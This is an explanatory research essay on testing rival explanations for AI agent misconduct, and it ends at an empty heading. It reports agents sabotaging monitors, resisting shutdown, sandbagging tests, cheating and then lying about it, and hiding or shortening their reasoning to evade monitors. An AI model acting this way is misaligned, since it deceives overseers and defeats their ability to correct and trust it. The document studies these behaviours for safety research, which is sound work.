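# Why did the agent misbehave? Testing rival explanations for misconduct in AI agent transcripts

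## What has to be explained when an agent misbehaves, and which explanations compete?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps. It calls a tool, such as a command line, a browser or an email account, reads the result and chooses its next step. A run is one complete attempt at a task. Its transcript is the written record of the prompt, the tool calls, their results and usually a chain of thought, which is the reasoning text the model writes before it acts or answers.

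Agents sometimes cheat, lie or break their rules. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) reviewed more than 183,000 transcripts from the social network X and found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 that they class as scheming or related to it. They define scheming as covertly pursuing goals that differ from those the model's developers or deployers intend. The related category is much wider, because even a single action against a user's intentions can count, whatever its cause. This total therefore counts behavior, and a transcript alone is rarely enough to tell whether an agent was hiding something or had simply misunderstood a request.

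Aditya and Gerson, two researchers in the MATS training program for AI safety, give a simple example. A coding agent at a leading AI company is found to have put a bug in the code that monitors it. Scheming is the most obvious of several possible explanations. Suppose the transcript shows a change of several hundred lines with one comparison reversed, so that the monitor skips commands it should record. The agent could have done this by accident, as a tired programmer might. Or it may have mistaken the monitor for leftover code and removed it. The damage is the same in each case, but the right response depends on the cause. If the agent was scheming, the company should take the model out of service, search its other work for sabotage and review its training. If the agent was confused, someone should rewrite the instructions, and if it made a slip, the company needs better tests and code review.

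Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. After watching models sabotage code and assist fraud in simulated workplaces, they argue that a model that never noticed the harm needs different safeguards from one that noticed and went ahead. *Model Incrimination*, a conference paper on how to investigate such behavior, starts from the premise that concerning behavior does not by itself establish misalignment, because benign causes can produce the same act.

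### Four meanings of "why"

"Why did the agent put the bug there?" can be a question about the trigger, the feature of the situation without which the agent would have left the monitor alone. For example, the monitor may have been slowing down a build that the prompt told the agent to speed up. The question can also be about what the model believed, for instance that the monitor was dead code or that the whole repository was a mock-up. It can be about what the model was trying to achieve, such as a faster build or a few hours without supervision. Or it can be about what in training produced the disposition, such as months of reward for passing tests with no penalty for how the model got them to pass.

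Explanations at different levels can all be true. An agent may have a trained habit of chasing passing tests, want a faster build on this occasion, believe that nobody reads the monitor's output, and then encounter a slow monitor that leads it to act on all three. An engineer who blames the prompt and a colleague who blames the training reward may therefore not disagree. Rival explanations give conflicting answers to the same question, such as "it thought the monitor was dead code" and "it knew the monitor was live".

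In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, one of the founders of the modern study of animal behavior, distinguished four questions within "why does the animal do that?" *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies them to AI, where they include what internal mechanism causes a behavior, what incentives shaped the model and what purpose the machine serves. That scheme has no separate category for belief, but an investigator of agents has to add one, because much agent misconduct depends on what the model believed about its surroundings.

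An action's trigger and its aim are easy to confuse. Aditya and Gerson separate motivating factors, which give a model a reason to act, from enabling factors, which only affect whether it acts on a reason it already has. They asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve a funding email for a company whose files showed that its main client used its product to surveil an ethnic minority. The model added a warning to the investors in 65% of runs. The prompt said the model was working in an automated process whose logs people seldom checked, and when the researchers cut that sentence, the rate fell to 51%. When they replaced the surveillance material with harmless files, the rate was zero with or without the sentence. The sentence was therefore an enabling factor, since it made the model more likely to warn investors only when the files gave it a reason to.

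Explanations based on belief have a different pitfall, because what a model writes about its beliefs may not match what drives its behavior. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, at first accepted its models' statements that they had mistaken real systems for simulated ones during security tests. It later concluded that it should not have relied on those statements alone. It now attributes part of the conduct to biased reasoning, in which the models read the evidence selectively, in a way that favored what they were already doing.

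### The rival explanations

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, whether or not it writes this down. Simulation belief is a model's belief that its surroundings are artificial and its actions harm nobody. Aditya and Gerson separate the two because a model can hold a simulation belief without knowing what the test measures, and would then have no clear way to adjust its behavior to suit the examiner.

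Evaluation awareness can also make misconduct either less or more likely. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which language models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where it said in its reasoning that it suspected a test, and in 39% of those where it did not. This gap would be expected if the model behaved better when it suspected a test, but the episodes that looked most like tests may also have been the easiest to refuse. In another episode, a model reasoned that the expected response in the evaluation was probably to go ahead with a risky pour, and it did so.

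A model may also recognize that it is being evaluated without that recognition causing its conduct. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six open models it examined internally distinguish evaluation from deployment, but *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) points out that a model may encode this distinction without changing its behavior. If evaluation awareness did cause the conduct, the remedy is to make tests more realistic and to put less trust in results from tests the model recognized. If the cause was instead a belief that the environment was simulated, the remedies are secure isolation, so that a mistaken model can't reach anything real, and training the model to treat its environment as real when in doubt.

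Objective misspecification is a mismatch between what people wanted and what they asked for or rewarded. The mismatch can be in the prompt. For example, if an instruction to get the build under five minutes doesn't say what must be preserved, the agent has to guess. The mismatch can also be in the training reward, where it leads to reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. *Countdown-Code* (2026) distinguishes this from scheming because a reward hacker optimizes exactly the target its designers set, and the designers set the wrong one. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cautions that an agent that exploits a loophole in deployment may have learned to do so from a flawed reward, but the exploit doesn't prove that it did.

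If the prompt was ambiguous, developers need to rewrite it. For problems in training, *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two repairs. Developers have to change the reward if it reinforces the wrong behavior. If the reward is reasonable but the training environment has a flaw, such as a grading script that the agent can overwrite, they have to fix the environment. The paper acknowledges that the boundary between the two cases is fuzzy, since reward and environment together define the task.

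Persona drift is a model's movement away from the assistant character its developers trained it to have, either within a run or as a result of further training. It can happen quickly. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B, talking to itself, drifted significantly within eight rounds. But drift depends heavily on the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the activations of Qwen 3 32B (the numbers a model computes internally while processing text) over 100 conversations on each of several kinds of subject. The model drifted far from its assistant character in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI self-awareness, but only slightly in coding. So when an agent misbehaves on a routine programming job, drift within the run starts as a weak candidate explanation.

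Drift through further training needs different remedies from drift within a run. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) discusses experiments in which a model trained to write insecure code went on to express a desire to harm people. This wider change did not appear when the training prompts openly asked for insecure code. One possible remedy is therefore to change the prompts around the troublesome training examples. For drift within a run, the remedies are shorter sessions and reminders of the intended character.

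Role imitation means acting out a stock character known from text, such as the ruthless businessman or the rogue AI of science fiction. The model's usual character need not have weakened first, because the prompt gives the model a role at the start. In an example from Marks and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 was given an opening line of reasoning about a secret goal that it must not reveal, and it filled in the goal as making paperclips, a standard example from writing about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that later training encouraged that goal in particular. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a test scenario when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. A deployer can address role imitation by removing the role from the prompt. A developer can also train the model on stories in which AI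 characters behave well, which Kutasov and colleagues found to reduce misconduct.

Plain confusion means that the agent misread its instructions, lost track of facts or made a slip, and had no aim that explains the harm. Confusion can look sinister. Aditya and Gerson found that DeepSeek R1 deliberately underperformed on a math test in a way that looked like self-preservation but came almost entirely from confusion about what the user wanted. Clearer instructions and simpler tools help, as does a check before any irreversible step.

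The remaining explanation is that the model has goals of its own, which neither the user nor the developer meant it to have. Self-preservation is the usual example, but it is hard to distinguish from a motive to finish the task. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* describes more than 100,000 trials across thirteen models, several of which sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. How often they did so depended on the wording of the instruction to allow shutdown and its position in the prompt. A model that has the goal of surviving for its own sake would block a shutdown, but so would a model that only has the goal of finishing its task, because being switched off would prevent that. Once the task is done, only the first model still has a reason to resist. A task-bound motive is dangerous too, since almost any task gives some reason to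 avoid interruption, but clear instructions are more likely to contain it. A model with a standing goal of its own needs to be retrained or withdrawn from service, with tight limits on its access in the meantime.

*Position* (2026), a paper on testing AI behavior, recounts the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan's rule that nobody should credit an animal with a higher mental faculty when a lower one would explain what it did. Applied to agents, the rule means considering confusion before scheming. This is a sensible starting point, but only that, because a model able to plan a sabotage may also be able to make it look like a mistake. The same paper cites the ethologist Frans de Waal's warning against treating a lack of evidence as evidence of absence.

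### What an intervention can separate

All of these explanations can fit a single transcript equally well, so investigators have to change something to choose between them. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) sets out the underlying idea, which philosophers call interventionism. One learns what a part of a system contributes by altering that part and seeing what happens to the outcome. Observing that two things go together is weaker evidence, because a confounder, a third factor that changes along with the one under study, could produce the effect by itself. To test an agent, investigators run the same prompt many times, count how often the misbehavior occurs, then change one feature and repeat the count. A change to the prompt or the environment for this purpose is called a counterfactual edit.

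Five interventions can help test the rival explanations above. Investigators can make the setting believable, with plausible names, dates and file histories. They can state the intended goal plainly. They can remove a business role, such as an instruction to act as a hard-driving manager. They can restart with a short context, giving a fresh copy of the model the same prompt and the current facts without the long history. They can also restore the model's usual character with a reminder or with steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activations. Each cell in the table gives the expected change in the rate of misbehavior if the explanation on the left were the main cause. These expectations follow from the definitions and would be less clear-cut if several causes were at work.

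| Main cause | Make the setting credibly real | State the intended goal plainly | Remove the business role | Restart with a short context | Restore the usual character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | Falls if the model misbehaved to suit the test; rises if it was on its best behavior | Falls if the model had guessed wrongly what the test wanted | Little change | Little change | Little change |
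| Simulation belief | Falls | Little change | Little change | Falls if the belief grew during the run | Little change |
| Ambiguous prompt | Little change | Falls | Falls only if the role carried the ambiguous goal | Little change | Little change |
| Flawed training reward | Little change | Small fall at most | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Persona drift within the run | Little change | Little change | Little change | Falls | Falls |
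| Persona drift from further training | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change | Falls |
| Role imitation | Little change | Small fall at most | Falls | Little change | Falls |
| Plain confusion | Little change | Falls | Little change | Falls if the long history caused the confusion | Little change |
| A goal of the model's own | Little change | Small fall at most | Little change | Little change | Little change |

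Some similar explanations are easy to tell apart. Misconduct caused by either role imitation or persona drift within the run stops when the agent's usual character is restored, but only misconduct caused by role imitation should stop when the role is removed.

Other pairs of explanations are harder to tell apart. The rows for a flawed training reward and for a goal of the model's own are identical, so none of the five interventions can separate them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, an essay on what training selects for, gives a reason to expect this. A model that wants reward for its own sake, a model that plays along now to gain power later, and a model with a bundle of habits that happened to score well can all behave identically in training. Separating them requires either changing the training or building a situation in which the habit and the supposed goal would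 lead to different actions.

An ambiguous prompt and a model's confusion about a prompt are nearly as hard to tell apart, because stating the goal plainly stops the misbehavior in both cases. Aditya and Gerson describe the same R1 result both ways. Having careful human readers look at the original wording can separate the two: the prompt is at fault if they also disagree about what it asks, and the model is at fault if they all read it the same way. Evaluation awareness and simulation belief are also hard to tell apart when the model misbehaved because it thought the test called for it. Under either explanation, a more credible setting lowers the rate of misbehavior, and stating the goal plainly distinguishes them only if the model had guessed wrong about what the test called for.

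### Counting runs

Models sample their outputs at random, so the same prompt can produce different runs, and comparing one run before an edit with one run after it shows almost nothing about the edit's effect. In one scenario of Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a training job in 11 of 20 runs. An investigator who looked at only one run would have had a nearly even chance of seeing no secret sabotage.

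Small counts mislead in subtler ways too. Gemini voiced suspicion of a test in 12 of those 20 runs. It sabotaged covertly in 7 of the 12, and in 4 of the other 8. That is 58% against 50%, which might look like a small effect of evaluation awareness. To see how little it means, one can compute a Wilson interval, a range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with a count. For an observed rate p in n runs, the 95% interval runs between the two values of

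(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The interval is roughly 32% to 81% for 7 of 12 runs and roughly 22% to 78% for 4 of 8. Suspicion of a test could therefore have raised the rate of sabotage considerably, lowered it, or had no effect. Lynch and colleagues treat the split as weak evidence either way. They regard 20 runs as enough to show that a behavior recurs in a model but too few to rank models by rate.

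An invented example shows how a larger count can favor one explanation over another. A company tells a coding agent to get a software build under five minutes. One slow part of the build is a module that records the agent's commands, and in 26 of 40 runs the agent alters the module so that it drops most of the records. One explanation is that the prompt was ambiguous, because it set a time limit without saying what had to be preserved. The other is that the agent had its own goal of escaping supervision. The investigators add a sentence to the prompt saying that every existing function must keep working. In 40 new runs, the agent disables most of the recording in 6.

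The rate dropped from 65% to 15%. The Wilson intervals, about 50% to 78% before the edit and 7% to 29% after it, do not overlap. Suppose the investigators had written down in advance that the rate after the edit would be near 20% if an ambiguous prompt caused the misconduct, and still near 65% if a wish to escape supervision caused it. The probability of seeing 6 cases in 40 runs is proportional to p⁶(1 − p)³⁴, where p is the underlying rate. This probability is more than a billion times higher at 20% than at 65%.

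A ratio that large rules out chance but few other explanations. The agent may still have wanted to escape supervision and used the time limit as an excuse. The new sentence would have removed that excuse, so the rate would have fallen either way. To test this, the investigators restore the original prompt and replace the slow module with one that formats help pages and has nothing to do with supervision. An agent that wanted to avoid being watched would have no reason to cripple this module, but one that read the time limit as overriding everything else should cripple it about as often as before. The agent cripples it in 27 of 40 runs, as the second explanation predicts. A wish to escape supervision therefore explains little of the behavior. But this result does not explain the 6 runs in which the agent crippled the recording module even after the prompt forbade it, so the investigators should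 read those transcripts next.

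## What does the model's own reasoning show about its motives?

Investigators can edit a prompt to test only the explanations they have already thought of, so they usually read the chain of thought first. Sometimes it contains a motive they had not considered. Aditya and Gerson gave DeepSeek R1 an easy math test and left among its files a note that appeared to come from an earlier instance of the same model. According to the note, that instance had replaced hard questions with easy ones so that nobody could properly assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. R1 then filled in a closing form about whether it had seen anything suspicious, and in almost half of the runs it answered no.

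R1 wrote repeatedly that it was the same model that wrote the note and should therefore act consistently with it, often after several paragraphs of wavering between honesty and preventing harm. This suggests that R1 lied to be consistent, rather than because it objected to weapons or had misunderstood the form. When the researchers changed the note's author to a human whistleblower, R1 lied far less often, as we would expect if this were its motive.

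The reasoning also shows how a model framed its task, even when its actions do not. In the funding-email experiment, Kimi K2.5 recognized the surveillance as a serious problem both when it warned the investors and when it kept quiet. In the runs where it kept quiet, it wrote that its job was only to make the pitch compelling and that disclosure was up to the company's leaders.

Outsiders often can't take this first step. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, records that in May 2026 OpenAI gave customers only summaries of its models' reasoning. Anthropic's interface could return the reasoning in full, summarize it or leave it out, depending on the model and settings. When the UK government's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on long simulated hacking tasks, it found that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing, according to OpenAI's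 *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model in September.

### Reading, grading and asking

The simplest technique is to read many runs by hand, including runs where the agent behaved well, and note every reason the model gives. Aditya and Gerson found other models helpful for this but think an investigator understands the most by reading the transcripts directly.

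Once a reader has a hypothesis, a second model can check how widely it applies. For the math test, the researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro 20 deceptive transcripts from R1 and 20 from each of three other models. Gemini scored each transcript from 1 (the reasoning focused on who had tampered with the test) to 5 (it focused on why). R1 scored much lower than the others. Because the topic of the reasoning may not be what caused the decision, the researchers also removed sentences about the note's author and let R1 continue without them.

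Another technique is to continue a finished run and ask the model why it acted, with either an open question or a forced choice. After each of 70 runs in which Kimi K2.5 had warned investors, the researchers asked whether it had wanted to protect them from a bad decision or use them to hold the company accountable, with "other" as a third option. It chose protection all 70 times. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model with one standard explanation for its behavior will repeat it every time.

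Investigators can ask a model what would have changed its mind and then test the answer. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) had seven models solve math word problems and then revise each problem so that their answer would become a given number. When a model was shown its revised problem without the earlier conversation, it gave that number in 0% to 13% of cases, depending on the model. Poor arithmetic accounts for some of this, and these were small and medium-sized models that are now old. But when the earlier conversation stayed in view, the range rose to 17% to 86%. A model's agreement with its own explanation in the same conversation is therefore poor confirmation, and investigators should test the explanation in a new conversation.

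Asking a model about the same act in the first and third person can show whether it applies a different standard to itself. In another of Aditya and Gerson's experiments, Kimi K2 Thinking had 15 guesses to find a number between 1 and 1,024. A program replied "higher" or "lower" but was wrong 30% of the time, and its source code included the location of the file that held the number. The model often read the file. Asked afterwards whether its solution was legitimate, it said yes in 16 of 20 cases. When the researchers described such a run in the third person and asked the same question, it never said yes. The model could evidently recognize the cheating, so its defense of its own run looks like rationalization. The comparison doesn't show whether the model believed the excuse while it was cheating or produced it only when asked.

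Investigators can also ask the model for its reasons during the run. The researchers required Kimi K2.5 to attach a justification to every tool call that changed the funding email. The advantage is that the model gives its reason as it acts, before anyone has questioned it. The requirement itself seems to have had little effect on the behavior, since the rates of whistleblowing stayed about the same and the model's reasoning did not mention the requirement in 84% of runs.

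### How often does a model mention what influenced it?

All of these techniques depend on faithfulness, the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what caused the action. Researchers usually measure it by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that an expert favors answer B. They keep the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer and count how often its reasoning acknowledges the hint. Because the hint affected the answer in these cases, an explanation that leaves it out is at best incomplete.

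In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint. When a hint swayed them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that acknowledged it, so length is not a sign of candor. Models that learned to exploit reward-earning hints during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

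How often a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on the kind of hint. Young also cites Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. This may be because a misleading hint gives the model something to argue against, while a helpful one fits into the solution without comment. If so, a model's reasoning is more likely to reveal a temptation it struggled with than a convenience it simply used.

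Young's own experiment extended the test to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of cases in which a model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency, doing so in 35.5% of cases.

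These rates depend partly on the classification method. When Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points. For hints that invited the model to agree with someone, two of the methods agreed barely more than they would by chance. Differences in method could account for a gap of five points between two models, but not a gap of 50. A keyword search also found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A keyword can match a passing mention as well as an admission of influence, but the difference is large enough to show why investigators want to see the reasoning as well as the final answer.

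Developers publish less about their current models. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose and found that none reports a full set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic's recent system cards include a score for unfaithful thinking. Such thinking still appears consistently, but less in the more powerful models. The most detailed results are for GPT-6 Astra, and they suggest the opposite.

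OpenAI had a second model, called a monitor, read only Astra's reasoning and judge what Astra had done, such as whether a planted hint had influenced its answer. The score depends on both the share of real cases the monitor catches and the share of innocent cases it clears. Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning. Much of the gap arose because Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes none.

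But on health questions that came with a patient's opinion, Astra scored lower even when its reasoning was as long as Sol's. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the rationale in its reasoning looked independent of the opinion, which is direct evidence that an influence shaped behavior without appearing in the reasoning. Yet Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so someone who reads only the reasoning would miss some admissions.

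Planted hints can reveal only one kind of unfaithfulness, in which the model settles on an answer and then constructs an explanation to fit it. Davies and Bearman describe two others. The model may need to produce the text to compute its answer, even though the words don't describe the computation. Or it may hide information in its choice of words, which is called steganography. Researchers test for the first by cutting or corrupting the reasoning to see whether the answer gets worse, and for the second by paraphrasing the reasoning. If a paraphrase that preserves the meaning lowers performance, the model was relying on something in the exact wording that a reader could not see.

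### How the text can mislead

The simplest failure is omission, in which the model doesn't mention a motive that influenced it. Suppose a motive influenced the model in ten runs, and the model mentions it 25% of the time, independently in each run. The chance that the model never mentions it is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, so finding no mention in ten transcripts would be fairly good evidence against the motive. If the model mentions it only 2% of the time, that chance is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, and finding no mention would be almost no evidence. Investigators rarely know the rate for the motive they are studying, and the hint experiments suggest that it could be close to either 2% or 25%.

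Models can also omit their reasons when they explain an answer afterwards. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added text to a model's reasoning that gave it a reason to leave an expected item, such as Einstein, out of its answer. Some reasons were mild, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name, while others expressed hatred of humans. The inserted reasons influenced the answers, but the models did not disclose them. The models had not written these passages, so they may treat their own reasons differently. Still, an investigator who had only asked for an explanation would have missed a motive written in the transcript.

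A model rationalizes when it constructs a reason to fit a choice it has already made. Its wording can reveal more than its argument. On coding tasks that could not be solved honestly, OpenAI found that Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code modularization, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called it bypassing the constraint. OpenAI does not regard this as proof of deliberate concealment, and a model that believed its own excuse would write the same thing. Investigators face the same difficulty with the biased reasoning that Anthropic came to suspect in its own models.

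Models also tend to endorse every motive available to them. Kimi K2.5 attached justifications to its tool calls. For nearly every warning to investors, it cited both investor protection and legal compliance, and for 84% it cited ethics. Such a list can't show which motive mattered most, and removing a different motive from the files changed the behavior more than removing the one cited most often. Aditya and Gerson got a more useful answer by making the model rank five motives. It ranked human rights first, which matched the results of editing the files. But a ranking can only include motives that the investigators thought to offer.

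A model's account can also depend on who it thinks will read it. After Kimi K2 Thinking had cheated in the number game, the researchers told it that they had no logs of the run and would disqualify models that had cheated. In 4 of 20 cases it lied, saying it had found the number by binary search. These lies show that by the time it was questioned, the model knew its method was unacceptable. The researchers made both statements at once, so the results don't show which one prompted the lies.

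OpenAI observed a similar effect in the reasoning itself. It instructed Astra to attack a honeypot, a decoy system set up to catch intruders, and a monitor with access only to the reasoning detected every successful attack. OpenAI then added a message that such a monitor was present, without asking Astra to evade it. Astra wrote much less reasoning, and the monitor caught a substantially smaller share of the attacks. Some successful attacks contained no reasoning. A monitor that also had access to Astra's actions still caught all of them. In a separate test, in which Astra deliberately answered questions wrongly, telling it about the monitor made no clear difference.

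Training can teach a model to hide its reasoning without anyone intending it. If developers penalize a model for writing about cheating, it can lower the penalty by no longer cheating or by cheating without writing about it. Davies and Bearman warn that such penalties push models toward concealment. Grading only the model's outputs may not prevent this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) cites work from the same year which found that models trained this way can still learn to obscure their reasoning, and that they carry this over to new tasks.

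Astra may be another example. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the model's reasoning, but Astra got better at controlling what it writes there during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is still investigating why. In reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), Astra followed instructions about how to reason 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When it was asked a trivia question and told to think about anything else, it described a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug in its reasoning, then answered correctly.

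Finally, a model's written reasoning can mislead the model that grades it. In one of OpenAI's sabotage tests, Astra followed instructions to route requests around a monitoring system while doing genuine benchmark work. It presented the change as a narrow, permitted test. A specialized monitor that could see both the reasoning and the actions did not rate the run suspicious enough to report. Conversely, some of GPT-5.6 Sol's honest coding runs looked like misconduct to the monitor because Sol had written about shortcuts that it tried and then reverted. A human reader should therefore check a sample of the transcripts that a grader cleared as well as those it flagged.

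### When is the reasoning most informative?

Several researchers think that results from planted hints make the chain of thought look less reliable than it is. A model needs no written reasoning to follow a hint to answer B, so it can leave the hint out and still give that answer. But a language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each token, so when a hard task requires a longer calculation, the model usually has to work through it in writing. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whom Davies and Bearman cite, found that models struggle to evade monitors when they need the chain of thought to complete the task.

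OpenAI tested whether Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol could hide long calculations inside innocent-looking text. It told them to secretly solve math problems, which took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, during a programming job and hide the numerical answer in the code. Neither model could do this undetected. Sol nearly always failed some problems that it could otherwise solve. Astra solved them, but a monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions caught it every time. The monitor was told to look for irrelevant mathematics, a more precise target than investigators usually have, but the result still suggests that Astra cannot hide such calculations.

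Results from OpenAI's sabotage tests fit this account. When Astra had step-by-step instructions, and so had less to work out, it more easily evaded monitors that read only its reasoning. In a test where it had to break out of a restricted environment, it evaded these monitors less often when its reasoning was longer, apparently because it had more chances to mention what it was doing.

A model's reasoning can also help predict its behavior even if it leaves out some of the causes. In the number game, whether Kimi K2 Thinking considered cheating in its opening reasoning predicted, with an F1 score of 0.92, whether it went on to cheat. An F1 score of 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. Davies and Bearman also cite Mayne and colleagues, who tested 18 frontier models and found that the models' explanations of themselves help people predict what the models do.

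This argument applies to misconduct that takes planning, such as finding a way through an unfamiliar security system or coordinating changes across many files, but not to acts that need little thought, such as telling a lie, deliberately giving a wrong answer or following a habit learned in training. When OpenAI told Astra to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous capabilities and to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

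Models are also becoming able to carry out more kinds of misconduct without writing down any reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without written reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol can solve half of the math problems that take a human 3.6 minutes, and Astra can solve half of those that take 30.9 minutes, though the institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. The coding agent that disabled its monitor by reversing one comparison could have done so deliberately and written nothing about it. If it had first needed to work out how an unfamiliar monitoring system worked, its written reasoning would be much more likely to show its goal.

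## How do edits to the prompt or environment separate one explanation from another?

R1's reasoning suggested that it hid the tampering with its math test to stay consistent with the earlier instance of itself. Aditya and Gerson edited the scenario to check this. Their steps work for most misconduct that investigators can reproduce.

The investigator first names the belief or motive that the edit should change. Here the candidates were a wish to be consistent and an objection to autonomous weapons. The investigator then chooses an edit that would have different effects under each explanation. If a human whistleblower wrote the note, R1 has just as much reason to object to weapons, but it has no earlier conduct of its own to match. The investigator then runs both versions many times. R1 hid the tampering in 46.9% of runs with the original note and 7.4% with the whistleblower's. In other models,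 the same edit at most halved the rate, so the size of the drop reflects something particular to R1.

The investigator then reads the reasoning from both versions to check whether the edit changed what it was supposed to change. R1 expressed doubts about the note in 12.2% of runs with the original author and 16.6% with the whistleblower. That gap is too small to explain the drop as R1 trusting its own note more than a stranger's.

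The last step is to repeat the test with a different edit, because any one wording can have accidental effects. The researchers deleted the note's closing appeal, "I hope you understand why I did this," and R1 again lied much less. This fits the consistency explanation but narrows it, since R1 seems to have followed its predecessor largely because of that appeal.

A control can rule out more mundane explanations. R1 might have answered no because it didn't think the question about suspicious materials covered the notes file. So the researchers wrote a version in which the earlier instance had tampered with the test for fun, which gave R1 little reason to protect it. R1 answered no in only 1 of 86 runs, so it had understood that the question covered the file.

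Everything the edit does not target has to stay the same, including the grading. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) uses three simulated workplaces with the same assigned goal, mailbox and tools. In the third, every message starts unopened, so the model has to find the facts itself. Comparing the third workplace with the second isolates the effect of that step. Fixed rules decide whether an action succeeds, and each conflict runs with the tools listed in two orders. But in a check of the grading on ten random runs from each workplace, the readings agreed on 9, 6 and 10 runs. If a grader makes more mistakes in one version than in the other, the measured rate can change even when the behavior has not.

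### The arithmetic test

Aditya and Gerson had models read a documentation file and then answer easy arithmetic questions. Under the rules in the file, a model that scored above 50% on arithmetic would not be deployed, and its developers would train it to forget the subject. R1 deliberately underperformed in 60.5% of runs and OpenAI's o3 in 31.6%. When the researchers reversed the rule so that low scores were penalized, models underperformed in only 5 of 432 runs, so they could clearly do the arithmetic.

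This looks like self-preservation, but R1's reasoning was full of uncertainty about what the user wanted, and it often took the threshold as a hint that it was supposed to fail. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a later essay from the same research group, suggests this happens because most of what a model finds in its environment during reinforcement learning is relevant to the task, so it may learn to treat any surprising document as part of its instructions.

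The researchers therefore needed to clear up the confusion without removing the threat, which they did in two ways. One version dropped a sentence about finding out whether the model could be deployed, labeled the passage on consequences as a comment for developers, and lengthened the documentation. The other moved that passage to a changelog, a record of edits to the file, where it appeared as deleted text. The changelog made clear that the policy still applied but that models were not meant to see it.

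After the combined edits, the changelog still showed that a high score was dangerous, so a model trying to protect itself would still have a reason to underperform. A model trying to do what the user wanted would not, because the edits made clear that nobody had asked it to fail. Underperformance fell to 4.2% in R1 and to zero in o3. Elsewhere in the same post, the researchers report 6.3% for R1 under their "more thorough" edits and don't explain the difference, but both figures are far below 60.5%.

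For R1, the edits and the written reasoning support the same explanation. The case is weaker for o3, because the investigators could not read its full reasoning. A researcher who had earlier tested o3 in a similar scenario objected that confusion did not explain its behavior, and tested many versions of the prompt, running each 200 times. In many versions without the sentence about deployment that was supposed to have confused o3, it still underperformed when a high score would lead to unlearning or prevent its deployment, but not when a high score had an unrelated consequence. Confusion caused by that sentence can't explain this pattern. The investigators conceded that they had overstated their conclusion about o3.

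The same critic objected more broadly that some combination of edits will make almost any misconduct disappear, so an investigator can always say that the model was confused. The investigators answered that they had developed the edits on R1 and applied them to o3 unchanged, and that neither edit contained an instruction to do its best. That is a good answer to the charge that they had searched for a convenient result, but the underlying problem remains because the changelog may have done more than clear up confusion. It also included a statement that the developers didn't want the model to act on the threshold, which might be enough to outweigh a weak wish to be deployed.

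Investigators can avoid circular analysis, in which they choose an edit because it worked and then cite the same runs as proof. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) takes explicit measures against this.

### The shutdown dispute

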